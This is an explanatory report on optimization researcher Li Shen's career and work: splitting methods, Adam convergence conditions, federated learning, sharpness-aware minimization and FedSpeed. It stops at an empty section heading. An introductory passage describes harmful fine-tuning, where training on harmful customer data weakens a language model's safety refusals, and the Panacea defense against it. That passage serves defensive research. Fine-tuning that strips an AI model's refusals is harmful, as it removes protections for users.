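# Li Shen: from optimization research at Tencent and JD Explore Academy to language-model safety at Sun Yat-sen University

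## Li Shen's training and posts, from South China University of Technology to Sun Yat-sen

Li Shen (沈力) is an optimization researcher at the Shenzhen campus of Sun Yat-sen University. Optimization is the mathematics of finding the input that gives a function its lowest value. Training a machine-learning model is an optimization problem, and most of Shen's papers study whether a training method reaches a good model and how much time and communication it needs.

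More recently, Shen has also published on the safety of language models, the systems behind chatbots. Developers train these models to refuse harmful requests, a process called safety alignment. Many of them then sell a service that trains the model further on a customer's own data. If that data contains harmful examples, the training weakens the refusals, a problem called harmful fine-tuning. The attack and many of the defenses are training runs, so a specialist in how training changes a model's weights already has the right skills. *Panacea* (Wang, Huang and colleagues, 2025), for example, poses its defense as a maximization problem over small changes to the weights. Shen is the corresponding author, and the second author, Tiansheng Huang, is Shen's former intern.

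### The posts, and a namesake

dblp's *Li Shen 0008*, an entry in a large bibliography of computer science, lists a PhD from South China University of Technology in 2017 and three later employers: the internet company Tencent in Shenzhen, JD Explore Academy in Beijing (a research institute of the retailer JD.com), and Sun Yat-sen's School of Cyber Science and Technology. Only the PhD has a date.

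The addresses on Shen's papers help trace the rest. *Adaptive Proximal Average Approximation for Composite Convex Minimization* (Shen, Liu and colleagues, 2017), a paper for the AAAI conference early that year, still lists Shen at the School of Mathematics in Guangzhou. *An Algorithmic Framework of Variable Metric Over-Relaxed Hybrid Proximal Extra-Gradient Method* (Shen, Sun and colleagues, 2018), from June 2018, gives Shen's address as Tencent AI Lab. The JD years are harder to date. The best sign is that the machine-learning researcher Dacheng Tao starts to appear on Shen's conference papers in 2022. The page *Li Shen* on the author index CSAuthors, with entries up to October 2024, still gives JD as the latest post, while the dblp entry, with papers up to March 2025, already lists Sun Yat-sen. Such indexes lag behind job moves, so Shen had changed jobs by early 2025 and possibly well before.

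Shen is one of eleven people named Li Shen on dblp, and one of two who worked at Tencent AI Lab in Shenzhen. The other, listed as *Li Shen 0005*, received a PhD from the Chinese Academy of Sciences in 2015, worked in Oxford's Visual Geometry Group, a computer-vision laboratory, from 2016 to 2018, and has also worked at Alibaba. Both dblp entries include a warning not to confuse the two, and *Learning Meta Representation for Agents in Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2023) has two authors named Li Shen. The safest way to tell them apart is by ORCID, a permanent identifier for researchers. CSAuthors lists 0000-0001-5659-3464 for the Shen in this report.

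### What a convergence proof promises

A model's behavior depends on its weights, the numbers that training adjusts. Training lowers the loss, which measures how badly the model does on given data. The gradient is the direction of change in the weights that raises the loss fastest, so the simplest method, gradient descent, repeatedly takes a small step the opposite way. Calculating the gradient over millions of examples takes a lot of computation, so nearly everyone estimates it from a small random batch of data. This noisy estimate is called a stochastic gradient.

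How much anyone can prove about such a method depends on the shape of the loss. A function is convex if the straight line between any two points on its graph never runs below the graph, as with a bowl. If every small step from a point on a convex graph leads upward, that point is the lowest on the whole graph. The loss of a neural network is nonconvex, with ridges and valleys, so a proof usually shows only that the gradient shrinks toward zero. This happens at the bottom of a valley but also on the flat pass between two valleys.

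Smoothness is a separate matter. In the sense Shen's papers use, a function f is smooth if its gradient never changes faster than a fixed multiple L of the distance moved:

‖∇f(x) − ∇f(y)‖ ≤ L‖x − y‖ for all x and y.

The constant L determines how long a step a method can safely take. The absolute value |x| has no such constant, because its slope jumps from −1 to 1 at zero. Statisticians like |x| because of this jump. Penalizing the absolute value of each coefficient pushes small coefficients to exactly zero, leaving a short list of variables that matter.

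A convergence proof guarantees that, under stated assumptions about the function and the step sizes, an optimization method's successive guesses approach a solution. Stronger proofs also establish how fast the error shrinks. For convex problems with at most one nonsmooth term, accelerated gradient methods reduce the error in proportion to 1/K² after K steps. For problems with several nonsmooth terms, subgradient descent, a crude general-purpose method, reduces it only in proportion to 1/√K. If all the constants were 1, reaching an error of 0.0001 would take 100 steps at the fast rate and 100 million at the slow one. These guarantees don't cover how well a model performs outside its training data, which Shen's later work on flat minima addresses.

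### Splitting a hard sum into easy pieces

Shen's first papers work in the gap between those two rates. The common problem is to minimize

f(x) + g₁(x) + g₂(x) + … + gₙ(x),

where f is convex and smooth and each g is convex but may have kinks. Typically f measures how badly a statistical model fits the data, and the g terms push its coefficients toward some structure. A standard test case, overlapping group Lasso, sorts the coefficients into groups and tries to switch off whole groups at once. Neighboring groups share members, so the terms pull on each other. Another, graph-guided fused Lasso, penalizes differences between coefficients that a graph links.

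A single kinked term is often easy to handle through its proximal mapping:

prox(x) = the y that minimizes g(y) + ‖y − x‖²/(2γ).

This trades a low value of g against distance from the current point x, and γ sets how much distance is acceptable. For the absolute value, the formula moves x toward zero by γ and stops if it reaches zero. A sum of several such terms usually has no formula, so splitting methods apply the mapping to one term at a time and then combine the results.

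The AAAI paper combines them by averaging. Yaoliang Yu's earlier method, PA-APG, had replaced the sum with an approximation whose proximal mapping is the average of the individual ones. The parameter γ controls both the length of the steps and the closeness of the approximation. Yu's method fixes γ in advance at a tiny value so that the final answer is accurate, but this also makes the steps short. Shen and colleagues start with a large γ and shrink it roughly as 1/k, where k counts the steps. They prove that the error falls as 1/k, with no extra work per step.

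Their experiments used synthetic data. On overlapping group Lasso with 40 groups, at the strictest tolerance, Yu's method took 18,087 iterations and the first of the two new variants took 653. With ten groups and the loosest tolerance, they took 124 and 25 iterations, which is much closer to the fivefold speed-up claimed in the abstract. On this problem, the speed-up grew as the tolerance became stricter, but it did not grow steadily with the number of groups. At the strictest tolerance, it was about 37-fold with ten groups, 76-fold with 20 and 28-fold with 40.

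Half a year later, at ICML, one of the main machine-learning conferences, Shen, Liu and colleagues (2017) took a different approach to the same sum in *GSOS*. The name is short for Gauss-Seidel operator splitting, after one of two old methods for solving systems of linear equations by repeated updates. The Jacobi method updates every unknown from the previous round's values, so all the updates can run in parallel. The Gauss-Seidel method updates the unknowns in order and uses each new value as soon as it has one. According to *GSOS*, earlier splitting methods for three or more terms all worked in the Jacobi manner. GSOS handles the terms in order, so the proximal mapping of the fifth term uses the results for the first four from the same round. This gives each mapping more recent values to work with, but it can't start until the earlier ones finish.

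GSOS gives each term its own copy of x and requires the copies to agree in the end. A matrix H with only zeros above its diagonal ties the copies together. Row i of H involves only copies 1 to i, which puts the terms in order. GSOS also over-relaxes, meaning it goes somewhat further along each step than the plain update would, by a factor it adjusts as it runs.

The usual convergence arguments rely on symmetry, and a triangular matrix is not symmetric, so the paper needed a new argument. It first shows that the solutions of the original problem can be obtained from the zeros of an operator built from the gradient of f, the kinks of the g terms and the condition that the copies agree. It then rewrites GSOS as a two-step procedure for finding such a zero, and convergence from any starting point follows from that form.

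GSOS also removes the requirement in Yu's method and the AAAI method that every g term have a bounded slope. That requirement rules out a hard constraint such as "no coefficient may be negative", which this framework represents as a term that jumps to infinity outside the allowed region. In the reported experiments on the two Lasso problems, GSOS beat the best existing algorithms. For a suitable choice of H, GSOS becomes the generalized forward-backward splitting method that Hugo Raguet and colleagues published in 2013.

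### The 2018 framework

The 2018 ICML paper, which Shen wrote with four colleagues at Tencent AI Lab, also aims mainly to find the family that individual algorithms belong to. At the lowest point of a smooth convex function, the gradient is zero. The paper's methods find the zero of a "maximal monotone operator", a generalization of the gradient that also covers kinks, constraints and saddle points. The classical method, the proximal point algorithm, requires an exact solution to a subproblem at every step, which can be about as hard to find as a solution to the original problem. Hybrid proximal extra-gradient methods, which Solodov and Svaiter introduced in 1999, accept a rough solution as long as its error stays below a fixed fraction of the distance moved, and then apply one corrective step. Shen and colleagues add over-relaxation to the corrective step and let the measure of distance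 change from step to step so that it can follow the curvature of the problem.

They then show that many known splitting algorithms are special cases, so one proof covers them all. After k steps, at least one of the guesses so far has an error of order 1/√k, and a weighted average of them has an error of order 1/k. For some of the algorithms, the general theorem improves on earlier results. The original analysis of the proximal-proximal-gradient method guaranteed convergence for step sizes below 3/(2L), and the new one raises the limit to 2/L.

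The authors make a good deal of the fact that stronger over-relaxation tightens their bounds, and that they have removed the old ceiling on it. The freedom is smaller than it sounds. The over-relaxation factor θ also enters the test for how rough a solution may be, and for the proximal-proximal-gradient method that test comes down to

θ + Lα/2 ≤ σ,

where α is the step size and σ is a constant below 1. A larger θ costs a smaller α.

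*A Generalized Matrix Splitting Algorithm* (Yuan, Zheng and colleagues, 2018), with Shen as third author, is another extension of the Gauss-Seidel idea. Its convergence guarantees are for convex problems, but the paper also applies the algorithm to nonconvex ones, such as sparse coding with a penalty that counts the nonzero coefficients. Training neural networks is also a nonconvex problem, and Shen's work turned to it in 2019 with a proof about when the popular optimizer Adam converges.

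### Co-authors and funding

Wei Liu was Shen's regular co-author in the early years. They began working together before Shen had a Tencent affiliation, since Liu was already at Tencent AI Lab when their AAAI paper appeared and Shen was still in Guangzhou. Liu later co-wrote GSOS, the 2018 framework and the Adam paper with Shen.

In the JD years Tao took over that place, and the subjects shifted to federated learning, which trains a model across many devices that keep their own data, and sharpness-aware minimization, which steers training toward flat regions of the loss. Of the 33 conference papers that dblp lists for Shen in 2024, Tao co-wrote 19 and Liu none. Liu still appears as a co-author in journals, which publish more slowly. Liu and Tao both co-wrote *DGL-GAN* (2025), on compressing image generators.

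Shen and Tao have continued to publish together since their time at JD. *Panacea* gives Tao's affiliation as Nanyang Technological University in Singapore and Shen's as Sun Yat-sen. The ACL Anthology's page *Li Shen* lists both on *O1-Pruner*, a 2026 paper about shortening the reasoning of language models, with Shen as last author.

Shen's AAAI paper acknowledges an open-project grant (A1613) from the State Key Lab of CAD&CG at Zhejiang University. In *Panacea*, Wang and colleagues credit Shen's support to China's National Key R&D Projects (2024YFC3307100), the National Natural Science Foundation of China (62576364), a key project under the Shenzhen Basic Research Project (JCYJ20241202124430041) and two awards from the CCF-DiDi GAIA Collaborative Research Funds (202419 and 202519). The Shenzhen grant number seems to contain the date 2 December 2024, which would fit a move to the city by that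 winter. The GAIA funds are a joint scheme of the China Computer Federation and the ride-hailing company DiDi, where two of *Panacea*'s nine authors work.

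## The 2019 proof of when Adam and RMSProp converge

Adam is the default optimizer for training neural networks, including large language models. Diederik Kingma and Jimmy Ba introduced it in 2014, with a proof that it converges on convex problems. In 2018, three researchers at Google found an error in the proof and constructed a simple problem on which Adam fails to converge. Later that year, in *A Sufficient Condition for Convergences of Adam and RMSProp*, Zou, Shen and colleagues (2018) worked out settings that guarantee convergence without changing the algorithm. Shen was then at Tencent AI Lab, where Fangyu Zou was an intern. The two contributed equally, and the paper was an oral presentation at the computer-vision conference CVPR in 2019.

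### How Adam takes a step

Adam is an adaptive method, meaning that it scales each weight's step by the size of that weight's past gradients. Write g_t for the stochastic gradient of one weight x at step t. Adam then computes

m_t = β m_{t−1} + (1 − β) g_t

v_t = θ v_{t−1} + (1 − θ) g_t²

x_{t+1} = x_t − α_t m_t / √v_t.

Here m is a running average of gradients, called momentum, and v is a running average of squared gradients. Dividing by √v makes a weight with gradients around 1,000 move about as far as one with gradients around 0.001. The base learning rate α_t sets the overall step length. Software libraries usually call the two averaging parameters β₁ and β₂, with defaults of 0.9 and 0.999. Kingma and Ba also correct both averages for starting at zero, and Zou and colleagues include this correction in α_t.

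The parameter θ controls how quickly Adam reduces the weight of past squared gradients. At θ = 0.99, a squared gradient keeps 37% of its initial weight after 100 steps. At θ = 0.999, it takes 1,000 steps to fall to that level. RMSProp is Adam with β = 0, so it has no momentum. AdaGrad, which predates both, divides by the square root of the sum of all past squared gradients, weighted equally.

### An example where Adam goes the wrong way

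The Google paper *On the Convergence of Adam and Beyond* (Reddi, Kale and Kumar, 2019) won a best-paper award at the 2018 ICLR conference. In it, Reddi, Kale and Kumar restrict x to the interval from −1 to 1 and repeat the losses Cx, −x and −x in that order, with C above 2. The three losses sum to (C − 2)x, so the best point is x = −1. They set β = 0 and θ = 1/(1 + C²).

If C = 3, then θ = 0.1. Gradient descent with a fixed step size moves x three units down and two units up each round, so it reaches −1. Adam rescales these moves. Once v has settled into its cycle, the gradient of 3 moves x down by about 1.05α, and the two gradients of −1 move it up by 0.76α and 0.97α. Adam therefore moves x up by about 0.68α per round and ends at +1, the worst point in the interval.

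The failure doesn't depend on θ = 0.1, a value nobody uses in training. Reddi and colleagues prove that for any fixed β and θ with β < √θ, there is a convex problem on which Adam fails to converge to the best point. With more typical values, the large gradient just has to be rarer. In one simulation, they used β = 0.9 and θ = 0.99, with a slope of 1010 one time in a hundred and −10 otherwise. The average slope is 0.2, so −1 is again the best point, but Adam again went to +1.

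They blame the effective step size α_t/√v_t, which can grow when v forgets a large gradient. Kingma and Ba's proof had assumed that it never grows. The remedy, AMSGrad, divides by the square root of the largest v seen so far:

v̂_t = max(v̂_{t−1}, v_t).

AMSGrad's convergence proof was also flawed. In *On the Convergence Proof of AMSGrad and a New Version*, Tran and Le (2019) found that it treated hyperparameters as equal when they are not, and gave a new proof. AMSGrad has better guarantees, but Adam still appears to be more widely used, according to *On the Convergence of Adam, Revisited* (2026). A guarantee for Adam itself is therefore useful.

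### The four conditions

Zou and colleagues keep Adam's update and let β and θ vary from step to step. They prove that Adam converges if:

1. **β_t ≤ β < 1** for some constant β. This rules out momentum that creeps toward 1, where new gradients would stop counting.
2. **0 < θ_t < 1, and θ_t never decreases.** This rules out a memory that gets shorter during training.
3. **χ_t = α_t/√(1 − θ_t) is "almost" non-increasing**, meaning that it stays between a_t and C₀a_t for some non-increasing sequence a_t and constant C₀. This rules out a memory that lengthens too fast for the step size. With α_t = 1/√t and θ_t = 1 − 1/t², for example, χ_t grows like √t.
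4. **(Σ α_t√(1 − θ_t)) / (T α_T) → 0** as the number of steps T grows, where the sum runs from 1 to T. This rules out every fixed θ, because with a non-increasing α_t the ratio never falls below √(1 − θ). It also rules out an α_t that shrinks as fast as 1/t.

A constant α_t also fails. If θ_t tends to 1, χ_t grows without limit, and if θ_t stays below a fixed number less than 1, the ratio does not tend to zero.

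Users can check all of this before training starts, because it involves only numbers they choose. But whether α_t/√v_t ever grows depends on the gradients that arise during training.

### Why they are enough

The proof assumes that the loss is smooth and has a lower bound, that the stochastic gradients are correct on average, and that their average squared length is bounded. It does not require the loss to be convex.

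Smoothness limits how much the loss can rise in a step Δ_t:

f(x_{t+1}) ≤ f(x_t) + ⟨∇f(x_t), Δ_t⟩ + (L/2)‖Δ_t‖².

In plain stochastic gradient descent, the step points against the true gradient on average, so the middle term is negative. The loss can't fall forever, so the gradient has to be small most of the time. This argument fails for Adam because g_t also appears in v_t, so an unusually large gradient shrinks its own step. This is why the more frequent small slopes outweigh the rare large one in the counterexample.

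Zou and colleagues replace g_t² inside v_t with its expected value. The scaling then no longer depends on the current batch, and the usual argument works again, apart from an error they have to bound. The error contains a factor of 1 − θ_t, the weight that v_t gives to the newest squared gradient, so it fades as θ_t approaches 1. Summing over T steps and picking one of them, τ, at random gives

(E‖∇f(x_τ)‖^{4/3})^{3/2} ≤ (C + C′ Σ α_t√(1 − θ_t)) / (T α_T),

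where C and C′ don't depend on T. The left side behaves like a squared gradient length. The odd exponents come from giving each weight its own step size. Under the four conditions, the right side goes to zero. This is a statement about a randomly chosen step and not about the last one.

### A fixed θ against a rising one

If α_t = 1/√t and θ is fixed, the ratio in the last condition approaches 2√(1 − θ) as T grows. With the same α_t, but θ₁ = 1/2 and θ_t = 1 − 1/t from the second step on, each term of the sum after the first is 1/t, so the sum grows like log T and the ratio falls like log T/√T.

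| Steps T | θ = 0.99 | θ = 0.999 | θ_t = 1 − 1/t |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 10,000 | 0.20 | 0.063 | 0.095 |
| 1 million | 0.20 | 0.063 | 0.014 |
| 100 million | 0.20 | 0.063 | 0.0019 |

These figures leave out the constants, so they compare the shape of the guarantees and don't predict actual gradients. Still, a fixed 0.999 gives a lower figure than the rising schedule at 10,000 steps, and a higher one only later. The leftover for a fixed θ also shrinks as θ nears 1, which Zou and colleagues give as a reason values like 0.999 work well in practice.

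More generally, they take α_t = η/tˢ and θ_t = 1 − c/tʳ, with 0 < r ≤ 2s < 2. The bound on the squared gradient then shrinks as

- T^{−r/2} if r/2 + s < 1,
- log T/T^{1−s} if r/2 + s = 1,
- 1/T^{1−s} if r/2 + s > 1.

The best choice is s = 1/2 and r = 1, the schedule in the last column of the table. When r is small, the bound shrinks very slowly. At s = 1/2 and r = 0.25, making it ten times smaller takes 100 million times as many steps.

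### The experiments

Zou and colleagues first ran Adam on the random version of the counterexample for 10 million steps, with α_t = 0.5/√t, β = 0.9 and five values of r from 0 to 1. (Their paper prints the common slope as 10 instead of −10, presumably a typo.) Adam converged for r = 0.5, 0.75 and 1, and it converged faster for larger r. It did not converge for r = 0, which is ordinary Adam with θ = 0.99.

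Adam also failed to converge for r = 0.25, although it should have according to the theory. They explain that θ_t had only reached about 0.9954 by the end of the run. When they changed the constant c so that θ_t rose from 0.99, Adam converged with r = 0.25. A guarantee about the limit can therefore be of little use over 10 million steps.

They then trained two image classifiers, LeNet and ResNet-18, for 100 epochs each. LeNet classified the handwritten digits of MNIST, and ResNet-18 classified the small color photos of CIFAR-100, which fall into 100 classes. Larger values of r lowered the training loss faster. AMSGrad and Adam with a fixed θ of 0.999 were the slowest and had the worst test accuracy.

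This comparison puts ordinary Adam at a disadvantage because every method used a base learning rate of 0.001/√t, which shrinks about 280-fold over the roughly 78,000 steps of the ResNet run. For a fixed θ, the paper's bound is best when the learning rate is constant, and the authors note that a constant rate often works better in practice. So the experiment supports the theory's ranking of schedules, but it doesn't show that a rising θ beats Adam as people usually run it.

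### AdaGrad as equal weights

A few months before the Adam paper, Zou, Shen and colleagues (2018), in *Weighted AdaGrad with Unified Momentum*, had found a simple way to put AdaGrad and Adam in one family. Write v_t as a weighted average of all past squared gradients:

v_t = (a₁g₁² + … + a_t g_t²) / (a₁ + … + a_t).

AdaGrad gives every step the same weight, a_i = 1. Adam's weights are a_i = θ^{−i}, which grow exponentially, so recent steps always dominate. In Adam's notation, equal weights correspond to θ_t = 1 − 1/t, so the best schedule in the 2019 paper is AdaGrad with momentum.

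The AdaGrad paper proves convergence for non-decreasing weights as long as log(a₁ + … + a_T) grows more slowly than √T. Weights that grow like any fixed power of t meet this condition because the logarithm then grows in proportion to log T, and the rate is again log T/√T. For Adam's weights, the logarithm grows in proportion to T, so the theorem does not cover them.

The proof covers two standard forms of momentum, heavy-ball and Nesterov. Both add up past steps, each scaled when it was taken, whereas Adam averages the raw gradients and scales the result by the current v. Experiments on four image networks gave mixed results. The heavy-ball version was the fastest of seven optimizers on MNIST, but plain stochastic gradient descent with momentum reduced the training loss slightly faster for GoogLeNet on CIFAR-10. The journal version was published in 2024 as *A Unified Analysis of AdaGrad With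 Weighted Aggregation and Momentum Acceleration*, and dblp lists Shen as its first author.

### Later proofs for fixed parameters

The four conditions are sufficient but not necessary, so a run that violates them may still converge. Nearly every run violates them, because practitioners keep θ fixed. GPT-3 and the Llama and DeepSeek models were trained with β = 0.9 and θ = 0.95. That θ would score about 0.45 in the table above, worse than any column there.

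In *Adam Converges Without Any Modification On Update Rules*, Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026) attribute much of this gap to whether the problem or the parameters are chosen first. Reddi and colleagues fix β and θ and then construct a problem on which Adam fails with those values, whereas practitioners tune the parameters to a given problem. For a fixed class of problems, Zhang and colleagues prove that Adam converges if β < √θ and θ is above a threshold that depends on the problem. The threshold rises with the number of batches in the dataset, so smaller batches need a larger θ. They also identify a region of β and θ below the threshold where Adam can diverge to infinity. A conference version appeared in 2022, and co-author Congliang Chen also co-wrote Shen's 2024 AdaGrad paper.

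Adam converges to a point of zero gradient if all the batch gradients vanish wherever the full gradient does, which is plausible for a network large enough to fit every example. Otherwise it only gets near such a point. The 2019 bound already had a similar remaining error, proportional to √(1 − θ). The larger advances are proving exact convergence in the first case and dropping the assumption of bounded gradients, which had ruled out divergence to infinity from the start.

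Zhang and colleagues also trained classifiers on MNIST and CIFAR-10 with 2,500 combinations of β and θ. The error was low for almost every β when θ was large, but 1.4 times larger in a region where both parameters were small. If a run goes badly, they advise first raising θ, and raising it more for small batches, then trying values of β below √θ.

Other work shows that a fixed θ can bias the result. *On the Convergence of Adam, Revisited* describes a theorem by Dereich, Do, Jentzen and von Wurstemberger that, for a class of random, strongly convex quadratic problems, Adam finds the true minimum if and only if the data distribution is symmetric. The counterexample's rare large slopes are an extreme case of asymmetry. *Convergence of Steepest Descent and Adam under Non-Uniform Smoothness* (2026) proves convergence theorems for RMSProp and Adam while relaxing another assumption of the 2019 proof,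 the single smoothness constant L.

### Optimizers for language models in 2025

Shen has kept working on adaptive methods, including AdaSAM, which combines them with sharpness-aware minimization. In February 2025, Shen was the sixth of eleven authors on *Stable-SPAM*, led by Tianjin Huang (not Tiansheng Huang, Shen's former intern). Its subtitle, *How to Train in 4-Bit More Stably than 16-Bit Adam*, is its main result. A 4-bit number has only 16 possible values, compared with 65,536 for a 16-bit number, so training in 4-bit saves memory but adds a lot of rounding error.

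The method builds on SPAM, a version of Adam by some of the same authors but not Shen. *Understanding Quantization of Optimizer States in LLM Pre-training* (2026) cites both and gives SPAM's full name as spike-aware Adam with momentum reset. If one gradient in Adam is 1,000 times its usual size, its square is a million times too large, and with θ = 0.999 it raises v about 1,000-fold. The spike's share of v then takes roughly 6,900 steps to fall back to the normal level, and until then that weight moves too slowly. Resetting the running averages removes what remains of the spike at once.

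## Federated learning and sharpness-aware minimization, 2022 to 2023

At JD Explore Academy, Shen worked on two problems that the Adam proof doesn't address. One is federated learning, which means training a model on data that can't leave the devices holding it. The other is that a model with a low training loss may still do badly on new data, which sharpness-aware minimization tries to prevent. By early 2023, Shen and co-authors were using sharpness-aware minimization in federated learning.

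### Federated averaging and drift

In federated learning, the devices might be phones, and they send the server updates instead of data. Brendan McMahan and colleagues introduced the standard method, federated averaging or FedAvg, in 2017. One round has three steps:

1. The server picks a random subset of the devices and sends them the current weights.
2. Each device takes K steps of stochastic gradient descent on its own data.
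3. The devices send back their new weights, and the server averages them.

Taking more local steps (a larger K) between averaging rounds reduces communication, which is usually the bottleneck. With K = 1, averaging the weights amounts to averaging the gradients, so FedAvg is ordinary training. With a larger K, each device's weights move toward values that suit its own data.

Suppose the model has a single weight w. Device A has the loss w²/2, which is lowest at w = 0, and device B has the loss 9(w − 10)²/2, which is lowest at w = 10. Their average is lowest at w = 9, because B's loss is steeper. With one small step per round, FedAvg converges to 9. If both devices instead train to their own lowest points, the server averages 0 and 10 and gets 5 every round, so more rounds don't help. This problem is called client drift, and it tends to get worse as the devices' data become more different.

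### The worst point nearby

Pierre Foret and three co-authors proposed sharpness-aware minimization (SAM) in 2020 to make models do better on new data. The idea is that a wide, flat valley of the loss is safer than a narrow ravine, where a small shift in the loss surface makes the loss jump. SAM therefore lowers the loss at the worst point near the current weights. Writing L(w) for the loss (and no longer for the smoothness constant), it solves

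min over w of [ max over ‖e‖ ≤ r of L(w + e) ].

The perturbation e is a small change to the weights, and r limits its length. Finding the exact worst e would be a hard problem of its own at every step, so SAM treats the loss near w as a straight slope:

L(w + e) ≈ L(w) + e · ∇L(w).

Only the last term depends on e. It equals the length of e times the length of the gradient times the cosine of the angle between them. It is therefore largest when e points along the gradient and has the full length r:

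e = r ∇L(w) / ‖∇L(w)‖.

If the gradient is (3, 4) and r = 0.05, the gradient's length is 5 and e = 0.05 × (3, 4)/5 = (0.03, 0.04). SAM then calculates a second gradient at w + e and uses it to take an ordinary step from w.

The loss (3x² + 4y²)/2 has this gradient, (3, 4), at the point (1, 1). At (1.03, 1.04), its gradient is (3.09, 4.16). The first component is 3% larger, and the second, in the direction where the loss curves more, is 4% larger. So the gradient at the second point adds the most push in the directions with the most curvature.

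Researchers disagree about whether flatness is the reason SAM works. Laurent Dinh and colleagues raised the main objection in 2017 in *Sharp Minima Can Generalize for Deep Nets*, and a network with two weights can illustrate it. The network multiplies its input by a, sets negative results to zero and multiplies the rest by b. Setting (a, b) to (1, 1) or (10, 0.1) gives the same output for every input, so both settings do equally well on new data. But if the correct output for the input 1 is 1 and the loss is half the squared error, the largest curvature at these weights is a² + b², which is 2 for the first pair and about 100 for the second. So sharpness in this sense can't by itself determine how well a model does on new data.

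A 2021 variant of SAM by Jungmin Kwon and colleagues scales the neighborhood along with the weights. This deals with the rescaling problem, but it doesn't show that flatness causes the better results. Showing that would take experiments that separate flatness from SAM's other effects. Dinh's 2017 objection is mathematical and still holds in 2026. Shen has kept flatness as a goal. dblp lists two journal papers by Shen from 2025 with flatness in the title, one on decentralized federated learning and one on continual learning, where a model learns tasks one after another.

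### Perturbing only some of the weights

A more practical objection is that SAM needs two gradients per step, which doubles the computation. In *Make Sharpness-Aware Minimization Stronger*, Mi, Shen and colleagues (2022) tried to reduce this computation by perturbing only some of the weights. Peng Mi was then an intern at JD, and Shen was the corresponding author. The paper appeared at NeurIPS, a leading machine-learning conference.

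Earlier work had found that only about 5% of a network's weights lie in sharp directions. Mi and colleagues also compared SAM's gradients with ordinary ones and found that, for most weights, the two differed by less than the size of the ordinary gradient. This suggests that much of the perturbation is unnecessary, although the test is loose, since a change of 90% would pass it.

Their method, Sparse SAM, multiplies e by a mask of zeros and ones. It updates the mask at intervals in one of two ways:

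- **Fisher information.** For a sample of training examples, the method squares the gradient of the log-probability that the model gives to the correct label. It perturbs the weights with the largest values, since small changes to them affect the predictions most.
- **Dynamic sparse training.** The method starts from a random mask. At each update, it drops the perturbed weights with the smallest gradients and adds the same number of unperturbed weights at random. The number it swaps shrinks over the course of training.

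With half the weights masked, both versions roughly matched full SAM in test accuracy:

| Network and images | Ordinary training | SAM | Fisher mask, 50% | Dynamic mask, 50% |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| ResNet-18, CIFAR-100 | 77.80% | 81.03% | 81.24% | 80.59% |
| WideResNet, CIFAR-100 | 81.93% | 84.20% | 85.16% | 84.99% |
| ResNet-50, ImageNet | 76.67% | 77.25% | 77.31% | 77.25% |
| Estimated computation | 1× | 2× | 1.65× | 1.65× |

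On ImageNet, the Fisher mask beats SAM by 30 of the 50,000 validation images, and Mi and colleagues give no error bars. It is fair to call the method as good as SAM, but it is plausibly better only for the WideResNet. Masking 90% of the weights lowers the estimated computation to 1.36× but also reduces accuracy on ImageNet, where the gain over ordinary training falls from 0.58 points with SAM to 0.07 with the Fisher mask and 0.33 with the dynamic mask.

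The computation figures are theoretical. They assume hardware that skips the masked weights, and Mi and colleagues did not report a measured speed-up. Nvidia's A100 chip can skip half the entries of a matrix if two in every group of four are zero, but neither rule for choosing the mask enforces that pattern.

In 2026, plain SAM still requires two gradient computations per step, because the second gradient is part of its definition. Variants that need less computation approximate SAM, for instance by making the perturbation sparse or updating it only occasionally. Whether the full computation is worthwhile depends on which other resources are limited, and in federated learning that is often communication.

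### FedSpeed

*FedSpeed*, published at ICLR 2023, combined a correction for drift with a SAM-like step. Yan Sun of the University of Sydney led the work, and Shen was again the corresponding author. Tiansheng Huang, by then at Georgia Tech, was a co-author.

In each round, a device starts from the server's weights x₀ and repeats

x ← x − η [ g̃ − c + (x − x₀)/λ ]

K times. Here η is the learning rate, g̃ is a mixture of two gradients, c is a correction that the device stores between rounds, and λ sets how far the device may wander. After the last step, the device updates its correction,

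c ← c − (x − x₀)/λ,

and sends x − λc to the server, which averages what it receives.

The term (x − x₀)/λ pulls the device's weights back toward the server's. It is the gradient of ‖x − x₀‖²/(2λ), the same distance penalty as in the proximal mappings of Shen's 2017 papers. An earlier method, FedProx, used this penalty without a correction. The penalty alone limits drift but doesn't remove it, because each device's weights end up at a compromise between that device's best point and x₀.

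The correction c removes the need for a compromise. In the two-device example, the best shared weight is 9, where A's loss has slope 9 and B's has slope −9. Once A has stored c = 9 and B has stored c = −9, the corrections cancel the slopes and, ignoring the perturbation, both devices' weights stay at 9. The devices send 9 − 9λ and 9 + 9λ, which average to 9.

The SAM-like part is in g̃. The device computes one gradient at x, moves uphill along it by a factor ρ, and computes a second gradient there on the same batch:

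g̃ = (1 − α) ∇F(x) + α ∇F(x + ρ∇F(x)),

where F is the device's loss. The experiments divide ρ by the length of the gradient, so α = 1 gives exactly the SAM gradient. To a first approximation, g̃ is the gradient of F + (αρ/2)‖∇F‖², a loss with a penalty on steepness. In a sweep with α = 1, a perturbation of length 0.1 raised accuracy from 83.97% to 85.72%, but a length of 0.2 gave only 84.35%.

Sun and colleagues prove that, for smooth nonconvex losses, FedSpeed's average squared gradient shrinks in proportion to 1/T after T rounds, provided that K, the number of local steps per round, grows in proportion to T. The total number of local steps is then proportional to T², so the rate relative to computation is the usual one for stochastic methods, one over the square root of the number of steps. The theorem therefore shows that devices can communicate less by doing more local work. The corresponding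 bound for FedAvg contains a K/T term, which does not shrink if K grows in proportion to T. The FedSpeed proof averages over all devices, but only 10% or 2% of them took part in each round of the experiments.

The experiments back up the claim about longer local training. Sun and colleagues raised the number of local passes over the data from 1 to 20 and cut the number of rounds to match. Accuracy fell by about 13.7% for FedAdam and 10.6% for FedCM, two earlier methods, while FedSpeed's varied by no more than 3.8%.

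FedSpeed's savings in communication depend on the target accuracy. On the small images of CIFAR-10, split unevenly among 100 simulated devices, it reached 85% accuracy in 380 rounds. The next fastest method, FedADMM, took 756, and FedAvg didn't reach 85% in 1,500. To reach 80%, FedSpeed took 169 rounds and FedAvg 472, but FedDyn, an older method with a similar correction, took 166. A device sends one set of weights per round with FedSpeed, as with FedAvg, so fewer rounds means proportionally less data.

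The second gradient made each FedSpeed round take 1.57 times as long as a FedAvg round. FedSpeed still reached 85% accuracy sooner than FedDyn, in 4,614 seconds rather than 5,644, because it needed fewer rounds. (The paper labels this run as using unevenly split data, but the round counts match the even split.) These timings come from a data-center GPU. The extra gradient would add more time on slow phones, and needing fewer rounds would save more time on a slow network.

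Sun and colleagues also tested the parts separately over 500 rounds. The pull toward x₀ alone gave 82.24% accuracy. Adding the correction raised this to 83.94%, adding the perturbation instead raised it to 83.88%, and adding both raised it to 85.70%. The two additions contribute about equally, and each still helps when the other is used.

### Making the devices agree on the perturbation

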